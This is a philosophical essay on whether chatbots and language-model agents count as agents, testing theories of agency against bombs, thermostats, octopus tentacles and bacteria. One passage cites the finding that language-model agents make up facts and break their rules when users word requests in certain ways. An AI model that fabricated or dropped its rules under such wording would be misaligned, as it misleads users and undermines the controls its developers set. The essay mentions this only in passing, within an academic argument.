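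Van Lier prefers to describe an agent as something that things can be "up to". Its nature, history and surroundings give it stable patterns of behaviour, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier leaves open whether language models meet this description. Their outputs follow learned probabilities and are partly random, which looks like a pattern with room for departures. However, it is unclear whether a model can choose not to respond. Chance alone can't be enough, since nothing is up to a roulette wheel, even though it also combines a stable pattern with unpredictable results.

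Figà-Talamanca raises a deeper objection in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle has to bend at a particular point to bring the food to the mouth, and the nerves in the tentacle, not the brain, determine that point. Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacle is interactive because it responds to touch and chemicals, autonomous because it can move without instructions from the brain, and adaptable because it stores patterns of movement that the octopus probably acquired through experience. The tentacle therefore meets all three criteria, even though the agent is the octopus and not the tentacle.

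To support that last claim, Figà-Talamanca imagines a detached tentacle making the same movement. We would have no reason to call this fetching rather than inspecting or twitching, because there would be no mouth to fetch the food to. The tentacle lacks "functional unity", which requires a system to both generate its own goals and pursue them. The tentacle only pursues goals. The octopus's brain is not an agent by this standard either, since it can arguably generate goals but doesn't carry them out. Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems are in the tentacle's position. The software in a self-driving car works out a route, but this counts as driving only because someone wants to go somewhere.

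The comparison is weakest on adaptability. The idea that the tentacle itself stores learned movements is a hypothesis, and the octopus's brain keeps the memory of what objects feel and taste like. If the tentacle doesn't learn, it fails Floridi and Sanders's third criterion and is not a counterexample. But the argument about goals doesn't depend on the biology, so changing or dropping the example would not refute it.

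Figà-Talamanca argues against treating AI systems as a special kind of agent, because a word loses its meaning if we keep adding exceptions to it. Figà-Talamanca prefers to call them scaffolds, parts of the environment that people use to support their thinking and acting. They are "responsive" scaffolds because they can change their behaviour somewhat independently of the user, and "contested" because it can be hard to say whose action the result is.

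A ship's crew is a harder case, because we can't fully understand what one sailor is doing without knowing how the whole ship is being sailed, yet the sailor is certainly an agent. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can still describe each sailor's conduct as intentional when we look at it alone, which we can't do with a compass. The contrast seems right for the compass, and it would also hold for an if-then chatbot. It is less clear that it holds for a language-model agent that runs a test, reads the error message and corrects a line of code. The customer set the agent's overall goal, as the captain set the sailor's, but the agent's steps make sense together even to someone who has no idea why the customer wanted the program.

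### An agent's own boundary and its own standard

The tentacle example raises the question of what makes something a whole agent rather than part of one. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from this question and argues that three conditions are each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but nothing in those objects makes them a single unit. A living cell, by contrast, continually produces and repairs itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that people give an artefact its identity, whereas an organism has its own. If every agent needed an observer to define it, that observer would need another observer,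 and so on without end.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system, and not only its surroundings, modulates the interaction between them. Barandiaran and colleagues consider measuring this by which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is still acting when most of its energy comes from the wind. They also consider measuring which side has more statistical influence on the interaction, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for most of the descent, and gravity dominates in both cases.

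Their solution uses three equations. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. Each side changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

So far the relation is symmetrical. But an agent can also, during some period, alter one of the conditions in Q, here called p, through a change in its own state:

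Δp = H(S)

Before the jump, the diver interacts with the world through the solid ground under her feet. A few muscle movements change this by putting her in free fall. An accident could do the same, so Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent change how it interacts with its environment systematically and repeatedly.

The normativity condition requires the system to regulate the exchange by a standard that it can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to reach the sugar it needs, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because they aren't guided by any goal or norm of hers. The standard must also be the system's own. A cell's norms come from what it must do to keep existing, not from a designer's judgment of whether it is working well.

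A system can meet some of the conditions but not others. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual with a norm, since it needs to stay within a certain temperature range, but its mother regulates the exchange. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions and is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, and they allow that norms can be stronger or weaker. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still understands agency as a form of organised autonomy, found in systems from the protocell, a primitive forerunner of the living cell, to the human being.

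### From built-in rules to agency

Symons and Abumusab introduce asymmetry by comparing a gliding bird with a cloud. The cloud's movement depends entirely on its physical and chemical properties and on the laws that govern its surroundings, while the bird exerts forces that alter its path. They argue that a chatbot meets all three conditions, at least at the level of conversation.

They argue that a chatbot is at least minimally an individual because people have conversations with it, and a conversation requires distinguishable participants. They reject the objection that only agents can converse because it assumes what it is supposed to prove.

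The argument for asymmetry relies on the chatbot's built-in rules. Chatbots such as Sparrow and ChatGPT adjust their responses according to constraints in their programming, so something inside the chatbot affects how the conversation goes, as the bird's movements affect its flight. The chatbot also follows the rules and expectations of its social environment, which is supposed to give it norms. Symons and Abumusab conclude that it has a minimal form of social agency, although they grant that it can't modify its goals or rethink the purpose of what it is doing.

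The bomb objection threatens this argument more directly than the others. A contact bomb also has a built-in rule, which makes it explode if the pressure on its fuse exceeds a certain amount. That rule determines how the bomb responds to its environment, so if a built-in rule is enough for asymmetry, the bomb has it too.

The sea mine shows that the argument about norms has the same problem. The mine's rule is to explode for some ships and not for others, so it has a standard by which it can go wrong. It fails if it sinks a hospital ship, just as a chatbot fails if it insults a customer. We could reply that this standard belongs to the navy and not to the mine, but by the same reasoning, a simple chatbot's standard belongs to the company.

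The table below applies the conditions as Barandiaran and colleagues state them, including the requirement that the boundary and the standard be the system's own.

| Device | Individuality? | Interactional asymmetry? | Normativity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | No: a factory gave it its boundary | No: it alters the exchange only once, by exploding | No: exploding on contact is its maker's aim |
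| Time bomb | No: it does nothing to maintain itself | No: it too has only one effect | No: a dud is a failure for the bomber |
| Selective sea mine | No: it can't renew its parts | No: it distinguishes ships but acts on them only once | No: the navy decides which ships are the wrong ones |
| Homing weapon | No: it is built to destroy itself | Yes: its steering repeatedly changes its relation to the target | No: a miss is a failure for whoever launched it |
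| Thermostat | No: we could equally count the boiler as part of it | Yes: it changes the temperature that it responds to | No: a householder chooses the temperature |
| If-then chatbot | No: the shop decides what belongs to it | Weakly: its reply may affect the next message | No: a wrong reply is wrong by the shop's standard |
| Language-model chatbot with written rules | No: people decide whether "it" is the model or one conversation | Yes: its replies steer the conversation | Doubtful: training gave it standards, but its existence doesn't depend on meeting them |
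| Language-model agent | No: people decide whether the harness is part of it | Yes: its steps determine much of its later input | Doubtful: it checks its work, but against a goal that someone gave it |

No device meets all three conditions. The bombs and the mine fail the asymmetry condition because it requires repeated changes. Symons and Abumusab could use this to answer the critic, but it would not help them much, because the homing weapon and the thermostat meet that requirement more clearly than the if-then chatbot does. The argument about individuality also looks weaker when compared with the original condition. If a chatbot is an individual because the people who talk to it treat it as a participant, then they have given it its identity, which is what Jonas says about artefacts.

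Barandiaran and colleagues do allow that a norm can come from society, provided that the individual internalises it and that success or failure has some effect on the individual. A defender could argue that training is a way of internalising norms. A language model does differ from the bomb, because it has to apply a rule against insults to sentences that nobody foresaw, while the bomb reacts to pressure on a fuse. But Symons and Abumusab base their case on built-in constraints, which the bomb also has.

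Symons and Abumusab suggest that Floridi and Sanders's criteria roughly match these three conditions, with autonomy corresponding to individuality. But a time bomb is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, since it changes its state without a stimulus, even though it does nothing to make or maintain its own boundary.

### One ladder or five scales

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) reads the three conditions more generously and concludes that every AI system meets them. On this reading, a system has individuality because its programming must distinguish it from the environment it interacts with. It has asymmetry because it uses up computing resources to produce its effects. It trivially has normativity because every system has some goal, even if only to carry out the function it was given.

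A contact bomb meets these conditions nearly as easily. It responds to things outside it, uses up its explosive to produce its effect, and performs the function its maker gave it. Longin's reading also measures asymmetry by the resources a system expends, a measure that Barandiaran and colleagues rejected because the gliding bird is a counterexample.

Longin proposes a gradual account of agency, because the broad notion counts all AI systems as agents and so can't distinguish among them, while a notion that requires humanlike intentions excludes them all. The broad notion is the lowest level of this account and the intentional one is the highest, with other kinds of agency between them. One middle level draws on a theory of how young children and primates keep track of what others believe without a fully developed understanding of minds. To reach this level, a system must connect the movements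 it observes with the goals they serve, register where it encountered an object, and act as if the object were still there. A homing weapon registers where its target is, but it doesn't connect the target's movements with any purpose. Longin thinks few AI systems reach this level, because designers would have to build them specifically to do so.

This gradual account sets requirements for each level of agency, so it is a series of thresholds. It can explain why one system is more of an agent than another, but it doesn't answer the bomb objection, because a bomb meets the requirements for the lowest level and so still counts as an agent.

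In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions rather than on a single scale. One system can therefore be ahead of another on some dimensions and behind it on others, in which case it may make no sense to ask which has more agency.

A system reaches the lowest level of goal-directedness if attributing goals to it helps us predict or explain its behaviour. A chess program qualifies because supposing that it is trying to capture the queen helps us predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't continually seek or maintain any state. A system at a higher level represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and selects the action with the highest expected value. This requires more than a habit, in which the system has learned that an action tends to work but doesn't represent the result.

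Dung defines autonomy as the extent to which a system functions without anyone's intentional intervention. A minimally autonomous system can start its own behaviour. Computer-controlled characters in a video game can do this, but a television can't, and neither can ChatGPT if it waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system must also learn, so that it develops behaviour and goals that its designer didn't deliberately give it. Cats are highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

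A system has efficacy, Dung's term for direct impact on the world, if its goal-directed behaviour changes things without someone else's help. A person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes has very little efficacy but is still an agent. Dung judges that a language model that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, because a person has to read the text and act on it. Dung excludes models that developers have augmented from this judgement, and a coding agent that edits files and runs programs does have some efficacy.

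Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. It requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an outcome has because of what it makes possible later, so a hard-wired sequence of steps doesn't count. Finally, intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing some and revising others. Many threshold theorists require something close to this for any agency at all, while Dung treats it as one of five dimensions.

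Dung's account shows that the usual reply to the bomb objection, that a chatbot has more agency than a bomb, is too vague to be true or false until the speaker names a dimension of agency. If the chatbot scores higher on one dimension and the bomb on another, the speaker also needs a reason to think the chatbot's advantage is the one that matters.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm holds that many robots have significant forms of agency, but typically collaborative agency, exercised under the supervision and authority of human partners. As Figà-Talamanca explains the view, the machine has a basic kind of agency because it pursues goals in a way that is sensitive to a representation of its environment, although its programmers or users set the goals. Van Lier extends this to language models. A user writes the prompt, checks the answer and asks for corrections, so the agent that produces a meaningful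 text is the user and the model together, with the user in charge. This account fits someone drafting a letter with a chatbot better than someone who leaves a coding agent to work alone for hours.

According to a passage that van Lier quotes, Nyholm's examples of robots with agency include automated cars and automated weapons systems. So at least one defender of machine agency wouldn't find it absurd to call some weapons agents. The contact bomb still isn't an agent on this account, because it doesn't represent its environment. The homing weapon is harder to exclude. If it counts as a junior partner of the person who launched it, comparing a chatbot with a weapon no longer shows that the chatbot isn't an agent.

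## The views that put bomb and chatbot on the same side of a line

Threshold theorists would not call a homing weapon an agent even to a small degree, because however well it steers, it falls below the line where they think agency begins. Some draw the line at mind, so that only something with intentions or reasons can act, while others draw it near life, so that only something that keeps itself in existence can. On either view, a contact bomb and an if-then chatbot both fall below the line, even though the chatbot is more complicated. People who draw the line at mind disagree about whether language models fall above it.

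### Acting for a reason

The standard account of action comes from Anscombe and Davidson. On Anscombe's test, a woman raised her arm intentionally if she can answer the question "Why?" from her own point of view, for example with "to stop the bus". Wong explains that she need not have rehearsed the answer, as long as the reason is available to her. If her arm went up because someone tickled her in her sleep, she has no such answer, and neither does a bomb when it explodes.

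Davidson added a claim about causes. Don Berkich sets out Davidson's account in *Machine Intentions*, and it comes to three conditions. A person does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

1. She has a favourable attitude to doing B.
2. She believes that by doing A she will do B.
3. This attitude and this belief cause her to do A in the right way.

The words "in the right way" exclude lucky accidents. Suppose Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London". The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's belief and desire caused him to board, and he got what he wanted, but only by chance.

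Himma's requirement of consciousness makes this account much stricter for machines. Someone who doubts that a chatbot acts can point out that nobody has shown a chatbot to be conscious, without having to examine whether any of its internal states work like beliefs. But whether a chatbot is an agent then becomes as hard a question as whether it is conscious. Brey's version, which also requires rational judgement, is stricter still.

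Véliz requires sentience for moral agency rather than for agency in general. In Véliz's example, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The robot does what a kind person would do, but Véliz argues that the struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. A reason has to matter to whoever acts on it, and nothing matters to a robot that has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. If this is right, the robot has no reasons for anything else it does either, so on the standard account it isn't an agent of any kind.

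The argument fits older software best. Véliz writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it one way or another. That is true of the shop's if-then chatbot. But a language model may well respond differently to a good argument for a refund than to a bad one, without being reprogrammed. Véliz could reply that the model still doesn't care about the customer. That reply changes the requirement from responding to reasons to caring, and it is less obvious that all action requires caring. A clerk who stamps forms all day may care about none of them, although Véliz could say that the clerk cares about her wages.

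*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) defines an action as behaviour that has two explanations, a physical one in terms of biology or circuits and one that gives the agent's reasons. This test does not mention feeling. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, since it is unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and decided to bite. A hiccup also has only a physical explanation. But a man who holds his breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason, even if it is a poor one, which is that people have told him it works.

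Hooker then imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust, that washing up would make the rust worse, and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks the owner can reasonably regard the robot as an agent if she can routinely have conversations like this with it, even when she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

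The bomb and the if-then chatbot fail Hooker's test because neither can account for what it does, not because they are pre-programmed. A programmer could store the sentence "I am following company policy" for customers who type "why", but the chatbot could not answer the next question. A language model can keep answering, but it can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, whether or not that reason played any part in what it did. Hooker requires that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the machine, so a plausible answer isn't enough, and it may be hard to tell whether the machine acted on the reasons it gives.

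Hooker also concludes that unethical behaviour is never action. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient has reasons that would defeat themselves if everyone acted on them, since nobody would believe the lies. Hooker infers that these reasons can't explain the lie, so the lie wasn't an action. Most of us would say that the liar did act, but badly. We can keep the test and reject this conclusion if we require only that the reasons be coherent enough to make sense of the behaviour, as a liar's usually are.

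### Baker's argument that computers can't act

In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that no computer could ever act. As Berkich reconstructs it, her argument runs:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, something must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

Premise 2 relies on Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with approval, "I shall do it". No description can replace the word "I" in that thought. In the Greek story, Oedipus demands that someone find King Laius's killer, not realising that he is the killer. He could have learned a great deal about the killer without ever thinking "that's me". Baker concludes that no amount of outside information about a person forces her to think of that person as herself. A computer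 only transforms information by rules, so in Baker's view it could never arrive at the thought "I shall do it".

Berkich replies that premise 2 is false. He does not claim that machines are conscious, and thinks it would be daft for a roboticist to do so at this point. Davidson's conditions mention an attitude and a belief, but they don't require anyone to think "I". Baker could answer that the belief is still about oneself, because the person believes that *she* will do B by doing A. But a belief can be about oneself without involving the thought "I". It may only require that a system represent itself, as a robot does when it marks its own position on a map.

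Berkich adds the case of a caveman who climbs a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. If he first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the delay would probably kill him. This case is weaker than it seems, because Castañeda requires only a disposition to have the thought, which the caveman can have without stopping to think. The point about self-representation is better, but it only removes an obstacle and doesn't show that any machine has the attitudes and beliefs that Davidson's conditions require.

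Baker later relaxed her requirements. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and other animals have and which is enough for minimal agency. A dog that wants its bone and digs where it buried it is reasoning from its own point of view, without any concept of itself. Baker also came to deny that artefacts are deficient because someone made them for a purpose. These changes don't make a chatbot an agent, but if minimal agency doesn't need the irreducible perspective, her 1981 argument can't show that no machine could have it.

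### Infants and animals

Most people would think a line that leaves out dogs and babies is in the wrong place. The standard account has trouble with them because it relies on Anscombe's question, which they can't answer. According to Wong, the prevailing view among philosophers used to be that action requires reasons and reasons require language, and Davidson denied that animals have beliefs. Elisabeth Pacherie attributes the difficulty to philosophers' tendency to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

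One answer is that babies and dogs have reasons they can't state. A dog digs because it wants the bone, even though it can't tell us so. This answer keeps the connection between action and reasons without requiring language, though it works less well for spiders than for dogs.

Others accept that some action needs no reasons. Wong discusses Tyler Burge's work on primitive agency, which need not involve reasons or even a mind. Physiologists make a related distinction between reflexes, which are inflexible, and actions, which are flexible, goal-directed behaviour by the whole organism. This distinction still excludes the contact bomb, since its explosion is as inflexible as a knee jerk. But a homing weapon pursues its target flexibly, so anyone who counts the spider as an agent because it is flexible needs a separate reason to exclude the weapon.

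A threshold theorist can also insist that infants do not yet act, strictly speaking. This is consistent, but it implies that a toddler who pulls a dog's tail affects the dog only in the way a fire affects a log.

None of these answers supports counting the if-then chatbot as an agent. It has no wants it can't state, and its response to the word "refund" is as inflexible as a reflex.

### Beliefs and desires in language agents

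A threshold for agency can admit some machines. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose one intended for artificial agents. Even a threshold that requires a mind might separate the bomb from some chatbots. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that on almost all the theories they consider, some existing AI systems can have beliefs and desires. Their main question is whether these systems can have welfare, but if they are right, the systems also have the states that Davidson's account requires.

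Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each character is a language agent, a language model in a harness. The harness records what the character observes as sentences in a file. It has the model score these memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a daily plan, which can change as things happen. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That character met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions.

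On Robert Stalnaker's theory, someone who desires a thing is inclined to do whatever would bring it about if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes a thing is inclined to do whatever would get her what she wants if that belief and her other beliefs were true. The party planner fits this description. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold, roughly, that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make good sense of its behaviour. Without the goal of a party, little connects the planner's day of separate conversations.

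Representationalists require more, since they think beliefs and desires are internal representations that cause behaviour. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the debate, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the characters have these too, as English sentences in memory. Theories that include conscious experience are the exception, but even on one of these, Eric Schwitzgebel's, an unconscious language agent could be a borderline believer.

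Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple learning program could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. A homing weapon responds to changes in its target's course in ways that promote a hit, so a critic can use it against Stalnaker's theory, as others use the contact bomb against the textbook definition of an agent. Interpretationists can answer that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. An engineer can explain the weapon's steering without mentioning beliefs.

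The slides also describe what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the Reality Requirement: something has mental states only if no one else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain all of that behaviour. A marionette might move exactly as if it had beliefs and desires, but it fails the requirement because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain that movement. Smallville's characters meet the requirement because no designer had beliefs about the particular things they would say and do.

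The shop's if-then chatbot is much closer to the marionette. Its programmer chose the paragraph on refunds, wanted customers who typed "refund" to see it, and believed the rule would make this happen. The maker of a contact bomb has similar beliefs and desires about the explosion. The Reality Requirement therefore separates the if-then chatbot from the language agent without measuring how clever either is. A homing weapon can pass it, since nobody had beliefs about each turn the weapon would make, but passing isn't enough for having a mind.

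Sceptics doubt that the sentences in a language agent's memory are beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that an AI system's outputs may not reflect any stable internal state that works as a belief, and treats the question as largely empirical. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide it into two questions, whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. The answers can differ, since a model might represent the rules of chess accurately but have no tendency to try to win.

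Some evidence supports the doubt about stability. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out that language model agents inherit the faults of their underlying models, which make up facts, behave unpredictably, and break their rules when users word requests in certain ways. Perrier and Bennett conclude that we should not presume that such agents have coherent goals. But coding agents can now pursue one goal for hours, and people are still agents even though they too can be inconsistent and suggestible. How much the faults matter depends on how common they are. If a trivial change of wording usually reversed what a system appeared to believe, we would have little reason to say that it believed anything.

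In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to treating language models as agents because they are models. A model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and perhaps a model of how people write about what they want doesn't want anything. This is a useful warning about a language model by itself, but it is less clear that it applies to a language agent. A storm model connected to a sprinkler system would make things wet, and a harness connects a language model to tools in much the same way.

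### Learning what pays off later

Agency may require less than beliefs and desires. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the most basic difference between agents and everything else. Unlike a glacier, a heart has a standard to meet, because it can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent either. Agents also have goals, which Butlin argues require a particular kind of history, such as a certain kind of learning.

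Butlin contrasts two sorts of machine learning. The first is supervised learning, which is how AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After AlexNet labelled a training picture, it received the correct label, and a procedure adjusted its numerical weights to make that label more likely next time. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin thinks AlexNet performs a function, as the heart does, but doesn't pursue a goal.

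In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards instead of correct answers, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. A program called DQN learned in this way to play Atari video games as well as people do. For each situation s and action a, it estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes that action. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

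R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best action available there. The number γ determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose that in a game, opening a door earns 10 points and picking up its key earns nothing. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each error in full. When it first opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 9, although doing so has never earned a point. From then on, it picks up the key because that leads to the points for opening the door. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and proposes that reinforcement learners are agents because they are capable of it.

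Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes a similar ability, modelling what the outcomes of one's actions would be, the essential property of agency. The two criteria differ over a chess program that compares possible moves by rules a programmer wrote. The program models outcomes, so it seems to be an agent by the 2026 paper's criterion. But it has learned nothing, and Butlin's account of minimal agency requires learning.

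Language models are first trained in a similar way to AlexNet, with the next word in the text serving as the correct answer. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of the model's replies. According to the slides, Butlin's later work on language agents treats a chatbot without this further training as a borderline case. It counts a chatbot with this training as an agent, with the reservation that the training rewards single replies and not whole conversations. Smallville's characters also count as agents, because memory and reflection let them learn which steps serve their goals. This version of the criterion excludes anything whose useful behaviour comes entirely from its designer's knowledge, such as a thermostat, an ordinary homing weapon or an if-then chatbot.

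Butlin still doubts that existing language agents have desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees nothing good about doing so. The man seems to have a goal without a desire, because the goal isn't connected to anything else he cares about. Butlin thinks the characters in Smallville may lack a similar connection, since designers wrote their goals and no process makes those goals fit together.

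This case is awkward for the standard account. The man surely acts when he turns on a radio, so if he has no desire to do it, some actions don't require a desire. Threshold theorists could say that he has a "favourable attitude" in a broad sense that covers any state that moves him to act. But the broader that sense is, the easier it is for a machine to have such an attitude.

### What a bacterium has at stake

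The radio man's goal also seems hollow because nothing happens to him if a radio stays off. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, takes up Dennett's late suggestion that genuine minds need parts with their own simpler forms of caring. It describes systems that don't "really care" as having no "skin in the game". People who draw the line near life explain what a system would need to have something at stake.

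Most people who hold these views are enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Barandiaran and colleagues define a minimal agent as a system that has its own boundary and regulates its exchange with its surroundings by its own standard. For enactivists, a standard belongs to a system only if the system's continued existence depends on meeting it.

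A bacterium that swims towards sugar is the usual example. It constantly uses energy from sugar to rebuild its membrane and the molecules inside it. As it swims, it compares the concentration of sugar now with the concentration a moment ago. It mostly keeps going while the concentration rises, and soon tumbles and sets off in a new direction when it falls. The sugar it reaches helps to rebuild the sensors and motors that got it there, and if it goes the wrong way for long enough, it dies. A turn can therefore be good or bad for the bacterium itself, without anyone having to decide which.

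A thermostat isn't harmed when it lets the room get cold, and the failure matters only to the householder. Enactivists call a bacterium precarious because it is fragile and stays intact only through its own activity. A contact bomb is also fragile, but it isn't precarious in this sense, because nothing it does keeps it from breaking.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this idea to language models and deny that the models are agents. They concede that the models easily count as agents on theories that identify the mind with drawing inferences from representations of the world. On their own theory, a language model isn't an individual, because people build and maintain it and its own activity doesn't produce it. It is even hard to say whether the individual would be the trained network, the text passing through it, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what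 it computes.

They also argue that the model has no standard of its own, because engineers defined the error that training reduces, and a wrong answer doesn't put the model's existence at risk. Finally, they argue that the model mostly reacts, since a prompt starts the process that leads to its next output. They allow that a harness changes this to some extent, because an agent's own outputs then alter the conditions that shape its later ones.

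Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but coding agents now find and correct errors in their own work. They could answer that an agent doesn't make the customer's standard its own by detecting when it has failed to meet it. They also compare language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he lost. That comparison doesn't help their case much, because he is plainly already acting when he writes the notes.

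They also classify language models as automata. On their account, an action gets its purpose from the agent who performs it, whereas an operation serves an end that someone else has defined. Machines perform operations, and an automaton is a machine that does so without human intervention but can't define its own identity or norms. A time bomb fits that description as well as ChatGPT does.

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish ChatGPT from other automata by calling it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", because it brings a vast body of human writing into conversation. People wrote those texts for purposes, so its output has the structure of purposeful speech although it has no purpose of its own. The user supplies the missing purpose, somewhat as we do when we imagine talking to an absent friend. Even so, they argue that a person working with a language model can have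 a new "midtended" form of agency, in which the machine comes closer than any earlier tool to helping produce her intentions.

### Why should fragility matter?

The bacterium shows how a standard can exist without a designer or an observer. That is a good reason to think that precariousness is one source of standards, but not that it is the only one. If a woman's body never needed food or repair and nothing could kill her, nothing she did would affect whether she continued to exist, but she could still raise her arm to stop a bus. A hunger striker is a more realistic problem for the view that precariousness is the only source, since she acts by a standard that endangers her life.

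Barandiaran and Almendros offer a partial answer, because they don't base human agency on metabolism alone. They describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains its identity through what the person does, and they think standards come from that identity as well as from metabolism. Someone who identifies as a philosopher, for instance, struggles to write her lines correctly. The hunger striker may be preserving herself as a person with certain commitments, and even the indestructible woman could lose the habits that make her who she is. This answers both cases but weakens the argument against machines. If a pattern of behaviour has to be precarious, rather than a body, it is harder to rule out in advance that software could have such a pattern.

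A self-repairing robot tests the view more directly. Suppose it finds its own power, detects when its parts are wearing out and replaces them. If the new parts come from a factory, an enactivist can say that the robot does not produce itself, although animals also live on things they didn't make. If it makes its own sensors, motors and casing from raw materials, and would soon stop working if it didn't, it is hard to see what the bacterium has that the robot lacks. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept such a robot as an agent, since they don't require agents to be alive.

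Suppose that two robots run the same language model and write equally good software, but only one repairs itself. It would be odd if only that one could act, since the other can write and explain code just as well. An enactivist could say that the self-repairing robot acts when it looks for power, but not when it writes code, unless the code helps to keep it going. That may be right about whose standard the code has to meet, but it is much less convincing about whether the robot wrote the code.

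### Four lines and eight devices

The table below applies four of these lines to the test devices. Himma requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument suggests requiring beliefs and desires, conscious or not. Butlin requires a learned sensitivity to what serves a goal later on. Barandiaran and Almendros require a system to maintain itself and to have standards that come from doing so.

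| Device | Is it conscious? | Does it have beliefs and desires? | Has it learned what serves a goal? | Does it maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | No | No: its mechanism explains the explosion | No: it can't learn | No: nothing it does preserves it |
| Time bomb | No | No: its clock explains the explosion | No: it can't learn | No: it runs towards its own destruction |
| Selective sea mine | No | No: its sensors and fixed rule explain which ships it spares | No: engineers gave it the rule | No: it can't repair itself |
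| Homing weapon | No | Doubtful: it moves as if it wanted to hit the target, but engineering explains this too | No: engineers gave it its steering rule | No: success destroys it |
| Thermostat | No | Doubtful: "it wants 20 degrees" adds little to a description of its wiring | No: a householder sets the temperature | No: a cold room does it no harm |
| If-then chatbot | No | No: its programmer's beliefs and desires explain each reply | No: it can't learn | No: a wrong reply does it no harm |
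| Language-model chatbot with written rules | Nobody has shown that it is | Disputed: its apparent beliefs may not be stable | Yes, if its training included reinforcement learning, though with reservations | No: people build and maintain it |
| Language-model agent | Nobody has shown that it is | Yes, if sentences in its memory work as beliefs and desires | Yes, if it can use results to learn which steps serve its goal | No: but its own steps affect much of what it reacts to |

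The if-then chatbot is on the same side as the contact bomb in every column. Anyone who thinks the chatbot is a modest agent therefore has to reject all four lines, including Butlin's, which requires neither consciousness nor life and counts a program that has only learned to fetch a key as an agent. The homing weapon and the thermostat come slightly closer to crossing a line than the chatbot does, because they might have something like a goal on an undemanding theory of belief.

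## Does a scale of agency need a starting point?

A defender who says only that a chatbot has more agency than a bomb hasn't told the critic whether the bomb has any, because a thing can have more agency than something that has none. A pond, for example, has more fish than a car park. When Abumusab writes that chatbots have much more agency than bacteria, the meaning is clear because he already counts bacteria as agents. The same comparison with a bomb is much less clear.

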